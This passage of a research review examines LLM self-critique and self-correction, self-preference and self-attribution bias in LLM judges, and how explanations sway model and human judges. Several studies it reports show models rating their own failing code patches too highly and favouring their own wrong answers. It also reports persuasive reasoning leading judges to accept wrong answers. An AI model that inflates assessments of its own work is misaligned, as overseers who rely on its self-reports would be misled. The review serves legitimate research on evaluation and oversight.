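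This may also explain part of the disagreement with Stechly and colleagues, who described the problems in ordinary language. When Bohnet and colleagues did the same, using critique templates from Stechly and colleagues' paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the formal language and a chain of thought, it improved from 39.2% to 65.0%.

### Correcting an error partway through

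Models can also correct themselves before they finish an answer, without a separate request for a critique. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, then another model inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model continued from there. The table shows the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems each model solved.

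| Model | No planted error | Error planted in its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, recovered best. Ordinary large models also recovered in many cases, which suggests that training for long reasoning strengthens an existing ability. QwQ depended on its own style of writing. Its score fell to 24.0% when another model wrote the beginning, while DeepSeek-R1 still reached 87.0%.

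Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to catch. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate. Llama's text was altered to use 1.5, and the model detected the mismatch. Such an error contradicts a number the model can still read, whereas its own errors often come from misunderstanding the problem. In the experiments described in an earlier section, Phan and colleagues also found that models silently corrected planted errors much more often than their own.

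In Tao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was excellent at recovering from planted errors but gained almost nothing from a second pass. One explanation is that a reasoning model has already checked its work in its chain of thought, so the remaining errors are ones it missed and may well miss again.

### Can revision help without new information?

Huang and colleagues offer an intuitive reason why self-critique should fail. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be the best the model can give in response to it. A request for feedback adds no information about the question and may lead the model away from that answer.

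Tao and colleagues put a similar argument in terms of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, X the question, K everything the model knows and A its first answer. The model produces A from X and K, perhaps with some random sampling, so A can't contain anything about Y that X and K don't. In symbols,

H(Y | X, K, A) = H(Y | X, K),

where H is the uncertainty about Y that remains given what follows the bar. A reasoner that had already drawn every possible conclusion from X and K would learn nothing from rereading A.

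This is correct for such an ideal reasoner, but language models have limited computation. Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to 8,633. The question fully determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty even before the first attempt, but a language model may not know the answer. If it happens to propose 89 and 97, the proposal adds no information in the technical sense, but the model can now check the answer with one multiplication, which is much easier than finding the primes.

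The argument also rules out improvements that do occur. A chain of thought contains no external information either, yet the judges in earlier sections became much more accurate at mathematics when they wrote one. People who revised their own answers in Tao and colleagues' experiment received no new information, so the argument can't explain why they improved and the models didn't. Bohnet and colleagues' models gained more than 20 points on several planning tasks without outside help. Tao and colleagues describe their claim as a prediction that experiments could falsify, and the planning results falsify it as a general rule.

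Their measurements don't depend on the theory. Tao and colleagues report changes in "information gain", but they acknowledge that this is a conversion of accuracy and squared error into bits. For film ratings, the formula is

½ log₂(first squared error / second squared error).

Claude's revision comes to −0.18 bits and the average person's to +0.14 bits. These numbers put the tasks on a common scale but add no evidence beyond the table.

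### When checking is easier than finding

The value of self-critique may depend on whether a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a valid coloring of a large network may take a long search, while checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this difference matters for language models. If a model mostly retrieves patterns similar to its training data, a task's formal difficulty is a poor predictor of how well the model will do. GPT-4's very poor performance at checking colorings is consistent with this view.

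Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that the method of checking matters a lot. Even a simple check doesn't help if the model gives an overall impression of the answer instead of carrying out the check. When the prompt made the model go through the rules one action at a time, its verdicts became reliable enough to help.

Rule-based plans are well suited to self-critique. Each check needs only one rule and the current state, both of which can be in the model's context, whereas finding a plan requires choosing among many possible sequences of actions. One broken rule is enough to reject a plan, and it shows the model what to change.

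No rule separates a film rating of 7 from an 8, so the only way to check a 7 is to read the review and rate it again. This is as hard as the original task and likely to repeat the same misjudgments. In Tao and colleagues' data, models changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. If a revision moves ratings up or down at random, regardless of their error, it raises the average squared error by the average square of the movement. For example, moving a quarter of the ratings by one point in a random direction adds 0.25.

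Whether the model judges its own work too kindly is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

### Spending the same compute on fresh answers

One round of self-critique takes three calls to the model, for an answer, a critique and a revision, so it should be compared with three independent answers. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for debate, in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's answers. On grade-school mathematics, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and a majority vote over independent answers reached 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%. A vote over only three answers reached 82.5%, whereas self-critique lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version of GPT-3.5.

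Voting works when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. It is less suited to essays or plans, because two good essays or two valid plans may have little in common. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld test, taking the most common of 15 plans raised success only from 40% to 42%.

For open-ended writing, Madaan and colleagues compared one refined ChatGPT output with four fresh ones, and people preferred the refined output to all four. This is some evidence for revision, but four rounds of feedback and revision take up to nine calls to the model, compared with four for the fresh outputs. The feedback prompts may also have given the model more information about what makes a good output, as they did in the task with given concepts. The 2022 experiment on summaries compared methods using equal computation, and its results didn't suggest that critiques were the best use of it.

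Bohnet and colleagues' self-critique took about six calls per problem, but they did not compare it with six plans written independently. A stricter test would have the model write each new plan without seeing its earlier ones, with the same critic deciding when to stop. That would show whether the critique helps the model write a better plan or only filters out bad ones.

Stechly and colleagues ran this comparison with a perfect checker. With up to 25 fresh answers, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems, 44% of the colorings and 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, more than with any kind of feedback over 15 rounds. Fresh answers also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each attempt. In ordinary Blocksworld, though, GPT-4 solved 72% of the problems with 25 fresh answers and 87% when the checker named the first error.

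Fresh answers also have limits, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time. GPT-4's average chance of solving a Game of 24 problem was 5% per attempt. If every problem had that same chance, 15 independent attempts would solve 54% of them, but GPT-4 solved 28% with that many attempts.

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports that, with newer models, critiques of each reasoning step improved accuracy more than voting did. GPT-5.4 answered at low reasoning effort, and the same model at high effort wrote the critiques. On 198 difficult science questions, four rounds of step-by-step critiques reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for a vote over five answers and 86.4% for critiques of the final answer only. On programming problems with the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 50.0%, 41.7% and 37.9%, respectively.

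These results fit the finding that step-by-step checks work better than overall impressions, but the comparison is weak. Chen ran each setup once and reported the score from whichever number of rounds worked best. The 94.9% is only four questions better than the 92.8% listed for a single answer, and voting, unusually, scored below that single answer. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 Nano went from 26.7% to 88.9% by voting alone. Voting is very unlikely to produce so large a gain, so the 26.7% is probably unreliable. The critic also reasoned at greater length than the answerer, so this doesn't test self-critique at equal effort.

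### Feedback from outside the model

Researchers on both sides agree that reliable external feedback helps. Kamoi and colleagues found this for programming, logic and factual questions, where the feedback came from running code, formal reasoning tools and web searches. Unlike self-critique, such feedback can give the model new information. For example, once the model has written a program, testing it can reveal a failure that wasn't obvious from the question or the model's own knowledge. The argument against revision doesn't apply in that case, because the first answer made the new information available.

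If a model can search the web only while revising, its improvement may come from the search rather than the revision. Kamoi and colleagues therefore recommend letting the model search before its first answer too.

Even accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may attribute a correct error message to the wrong part of its code. External feedback also takes time and infrastructure, and works only where something can check the answer.

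## Is a model more lenient with its own work, and does explaining correct that?

Researchers have tested for leniency in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- Self-preference means choosing one's own answer over someone else's. This is fair if one's own answer really is better.
- Self-attribution bias means rating an answer higher when it appears as one's own than when the identical answer appears as someone else's. Quality can't explain the difference, because the answer stays the same.
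- The self-correction blind spot means leaving an error in one's own text while correcting the same error in someone else's.

### Choosing its own answer

Much of this research started with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In its experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared their own news summaries with those by another model or a person, without being told who wrote each one. The models favored their own. For any pair of models, the two models' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%, although only one of two summaries can be better.

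The models could also recognize their own work to some extent. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles brought GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a version recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. When they labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own, but only in one of the two sets of articles. The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it couldn't show how much of the preference was justified by better summaries.

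Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using questions with known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The judges saw each pair in both orders, weren't told which model wrote which answer, and could call a tie.

Strong models were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. On mathematics problems that either Qwen2.5-72B or the model it was compared with had solved, but not both, Qwen was right in 97.3% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86.2% of the time. These figures are compatible because a strong model rarely fails on problems that a weaker one solves. The scarcity of such problems also makes the 86.2% uncertain, because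 it is an equally weighted average across seven comparison models, some of which had very few of them. Against GPT-4o, the figure was 53.3%.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps. The table shows the percentage of times a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one. The three figures in each cell are for a verdict alone, a verdict after a short chain of thought, and a verdict from a reasoning model of the same size derived from the same family.

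| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 → 22.8 → 15.3 | 48.1 → 41.2 → 40.2 | 65.4 → 21.1 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 → 21.2 → 17.6 | 73.4 → 68.5 → 61.9 | 44.1 → 34.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 19.3 → 17.0 | 63.6 → 40.4 → 33.1 | 47.7 → 32.7 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 → 27.0 → 24.0 | 68.4 → 63.3 → 53.1 | 53.6 → 41.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 → 56.2 → 34.6 | 76.0 → 57.1 → 55.9 | 50.2 → 30.1 → 5.4 |

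The rate fell at every step, though usually by less on knowledge questions, where reasoning generally helps judges less. The last step is hard to interpret because the reasoning models judged their own answers and so had different mistakes to find. A judge can also lower the rate just by calling more ties.

A more basic problem is that the table doesn't show whether the judges became less partial to their own answers or just better at spotting wrong ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer is failing to tell which answer is right, rather than favoring itself.

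In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 32.9% probability of being the better answer, compared with 37.6% for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B favored its own wrong answers, giving them 54.1% compared with 34.1% for the others, but on only 20 problems. Over 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the control. On the news summaries from 2024, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, by 18 and 23 percentage points on the two sets of articles.

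One objection is that a judge may believe its own wrong answer and reject a different wrong answer for that reason. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. The results were similar but less precise.

With this control, chain of thought no longer consistently reduced self-preference. It helped in some cases but tended to increase self-preference in Qwen models and on knowledge questions. Reasoning first makes a judge less likely to approve its own mistakes, but probably because it improves the judge's overall accuracy rather than reducing its bias toward its own work.

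Some self-preference seems to be real. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than other judges ranked them. Even Qwen did, although its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias. Whatever led a model to give a piece of medical advice could also lead it to approve of that advice later, so the bias may not be favoritism. But a judge's recognition of its own work may also play a part. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own, especially in programming.

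### Rating the same answer in a different place

When a model compares two answers, it is always possible that one really is better. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their experiment on code correctness, a model wrote a patch, which is a change to a program meant to fix a reported problem, and rated how likely it was to be correct on a ten-point scale. The software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The rating took place in one of three settings:

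- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in a user's message as a proposed solution.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.
- In the next turn, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

For patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. This means that fresh ratings put a working and a failing patch in the wrong order about once in 100 times, compared with about 11 times in 100 for same-turn ratings. The ratings got worse mainly because scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

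The wording of the prompts doesn't explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own work. Across the ten models, the inflation occurred mainly when a model rated patches it had actually written.

The models explained their ratings only after giving the score, so the explanation couldn't correct it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether writing a critique first would help. In a related test, Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how risky a patch was and varied the amount of hidden reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In the same setting, they also told models who had written a patch. This typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten, much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn did.

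Labels mattered more in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognize its own style. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. That preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

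Telling judges that a selection was their own rather than another language model's raised its average score by 0.43 points, no matter which model had made it. This happened even though the judges used high reasoning effort where they supported it. On research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Relative to the scale, a shift of 0.43 out of seven is only somewhat larger than half a point out of ten, and Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the larger effect of position. Story ideas also have no tests to pass, which leaves more room for a label to influence the score.

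### Why fixed examples can mislead

RewardBench and JudgeBench test a judge in the usual way, on a fixed set of answers whose quality is already known. Other models or people wrote most of these answers, whereas a coding agent that reviews its own work judges something it has just produced.

A developer who tested self-review by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches would find an AUROC of 0.99 in all three settings, and would see no reason to avoid asking a coding agent to rate its own patch in the same conversation. If the developer also used these examples to choose a cutoff, such as accepting every patch rated 8 or higher, more failing patches would meet the cutoff in use than in the test, because the model would rate its own failing patches higher. To measure how well self-evaluation works in practice, researchers need to have the model rate its own new answers, in the kind of conversation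 where people will use it.

### Errors that a model corrects only for others

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the answer given is 3. When this answer was in the model's reply, the model ended its turn without comment. When it was in the user's message, the model pointed out that the sum is 2. The blind spot is

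1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message),

where success means reaching the right final answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%.

Fourteen open models without long reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial questions to advanced mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left.

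This doesn't necessarily mean they were lenient. A wrong answer in a user's message calls for a response, but a model that has just finished its own reply can stop, since nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears. The models also started correcting themselves with little prompting. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With Qwen3-32B's thinking turned off, "Wait" raised the average success rate from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with thinking on.

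Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training data probably explains much of the difference. In several ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of long reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

The effect was much smaller for errors the models made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as coming from the user, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may not know enough to fix many of the rest. Disguising a model's work as someone else's would therefore correct few of its real mistakes. This fits the results on revision, where Tao and colleagues presented each answer as another annotator's and the models still barely improved.

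### Reviewing in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work to a new context before asking for a rating. This takes more computation than staying in the same conversation, where the software can reuse what it has already computed. Their results support this advice for ratings, but may not apply to finding specific faults, which is a different task.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested that task on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The same model reviewed them in several ways. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error.

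| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, only the finished work | 28.6% |

Review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance. Song originally reported a significant advantage over the single review as well, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records and averaging over the remaining runs.

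These results don't contradict the recommendation, because the experiment tested only planted errors. A fresh context might help more with mistakes the model made itself.

Using a different model as the reviewer may help further. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the same planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer and not from its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

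## Does an explanation inform another judge or only persuade it?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge wrote its own explanation. In practice, the judge often reads an explanation it didn't write. A chatbot justifies an answer and the user decides whether to believe it, or one model reads another's reasoning before grading the result. The explanation might help the judge see whether the answer is right, or it might only make the answer sound better.

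Both effects show up in how often the judge accepts answers. Let h be the share of right answers it accepts and w the share of wrong ones. If a share a of all answers is right, the judge's accuracy is

a·h + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

An explanation that informs the judge should widen the gap between h and w, while one that only persuades raises both. If both rise by the same amount δ, accuracy changes by

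δ·(2a − 1).

Suppose an explanation makes a judge accept 20 percentage points more of the right answers and 20 points more of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 16 points if 90% of the answers are right and falls by 12 points if 20% are, even though the explanation affects the judge the same way in both cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about people who take advice from AI. Anything that makes people follow a mostly correct system more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't spot its mistakes.

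The gap is only a rough measure, because a judge that already accepts 95% of right answers has little room to accept more. Signal detection theory more exactly separates a judge's readiness to accept answers from its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies it to models that judge answers about images. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted these models' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

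### Judges that read the answerer's reasoning

Tu and colleagues tested ten judges on 500 questions from each of three datasets, and six of the judges on a fourth. The datasets were Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition problems). In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning and the answers. The judge had to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was right, or "uncertain" otherwise.

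On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B judged 57.8% of the answers correct without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% after seeing it, though only 23.2% were right. All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak became less accurate when they saw the reasoning. For example, weak judges accepted a wrong answer to the question of who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" was, after reading reasoning that placed the song on the wrong album but was consistent from there to the wrong name.

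Two of the three strong judges seemed to benefit from seeing the reasoning. The share of correct verdicts rose from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-4o stayed at 74.0%. The table adds acceptance rates, calculated from the paper's error rates, and the results when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers instead. Each cell gives the percentage without the reasoning, then with it.

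| Judge | Answerer | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 74.0 → 74.0 | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 63.4 → 76.2 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 75.8 → 84.0 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.8 → 50.6 | 74 → 98 | 23 → 91 |
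| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0 → 51.6 | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.4 → 49.0 | 78 → 98 | 18 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0 → 55.8 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 |

Claude's accuracy rose because it became stricter after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning. It rejected many more wrong answers but also many more right ones, and this raised its accuracy because three quarters of the answers were wrong. If half had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy would still have risen, but only from 73% to 76%.

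Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge that read it, including the strong ones. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that a stronger model's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer. Using a strong judge therefore offers limited protection when the model that wrote the answer is also strong.

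On GSM8K, seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%, and most other judges improved too. Qwen3-8B improved because 94% of the answers were right and it accepted 99% of all answers when it saw the reasoning. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%. Four of the other five judges also did worse on this set, while Llama-3.1-8B improved from 52.9% to 63.6% by accepting more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

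A model's reasoning has much the same effect on its own judgment as on an outside judge's. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge of answers and reasoning from the same model.

All of these judges had to give a verdict straight away. Earlier sections showed that judges assess mathematics much better when they reason first, so a judge that solved the problem itself might be harder to mislead. Tu and colleagues did not test this.

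### What the judges react to

Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to find out what sways a judge. They disrupted its fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then tested the effect of factual errors by making some of these statements false, for instance changing 365 days to 100.

Placing the true statements at the start of the reasoning lowered acceptance from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate hardly changed. The same statements usually had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 39.2%. Making one statement false lowered acceptance a little further for Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, but making more of them false had no consistent effect. The printed prompts may partly explain this,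 because the version labeled as entirely wrong still includes the true statement that the Pacific is the largest ocean.

Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy drive the verdicts. But a stray remark about the Earth's orbit does not affect whether the answer is right. In this test 44.8% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted 1% of all answers rejected almost every right one. The strong judges noticed that something was wrong with the text, but this did not help them assess the answer. The edits were also crude, so the results may not show much about how judges react to small differences in fluency.

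Giving the judge arguments for both sides might make it harder to mislead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judge claims about Covid and the climate. Both did better after a single adviser argued for the right verdict and much worse after one argued for the wrong verdict. Debates between two advisers gave smaller gains but were less risky. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), model judges' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a single adviser and from 85.3% to 79.0% after a debate, though the drop after a debate was not statistically significant.

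### Critiques for human reviewers

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) is an early test with human reviewers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code for about 50 minutes per example, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

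CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone and had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by filtering out bad comments.

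Critiques helped people find real faults, as in the 2022 experiment on summaries. But all the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critique would lead someone to reject good code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to contractors, who found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. There was also no reference answer to show whether the critique had informed the contractors or only persuaded them to give a lower rating.

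### Do people's verdicts improve?

Three newer experiments measured how often people accept right and wrong answers.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw a model's answer with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

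Mishra and colleagues had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received explanations of the advice.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but generally couldn't solve the problems. Half of the AI's answers were right. Each group of 25 saw the answers either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation.

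| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| | With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| | With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| | With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Without explanation | 69.9 | 60.0 | 9.9 |
| | With explanation | 74.6 | 62.3 | 12.3 |
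| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| | Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| | Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

In all three experiments, explanations widened the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. This is more favorable than the usual summary, that explanations raise trust in both alike. The evidence is weak, though. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues found a significant difference between the effects of explanations on agreement with right and wrong answers. In the car experiment, explanations raised overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but the gain would have been only 1.2 points if half the advice had been wrong and acceptance rates had stayed the same.

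Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that chains of thought persuade without informing and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same number of wrong ones. Their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who saw two-sided explanations. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so differences of 7 points between groups could easily be due to chance.

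In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and a nonsignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. No one saw the two answers without explanations, so the answers alone may account for the improvement.

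### Points that a reader can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This would explain why a fluent account of the model's reasoning often helps so little.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this argument. Adding sources to bare answers increased agreement with the right ones by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with the wrong ones by 10 points, a statistically significant difference. Readers could check the answers against the linked sources, although 189 of the 308 never clicked a link.

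An explanation can also reveal its own mistake. For the question about Brazil, the model answered "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. When an explanation contradicted itself like this, people still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was none. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

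In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated checkable evidence from argument by showing different groups of people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. Participants used this output to help them judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

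When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only search results and verbatim quotes from web pages gained less when the fact-checker was right (79.3%), but did no worse than people without help when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Of the nine kinds of help tested, this was the only one that raised accuracy when the fact-checker was right without lowering it when the fact-checker was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments, each with its own evidence and verdict, had no significant effect in either case.

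People may also treat agreement between two AI assessments as confirmation when it isn't. Mishra and colleagues' AI assessed each car once from its photos and once from its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing this to people raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. But the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share errors.

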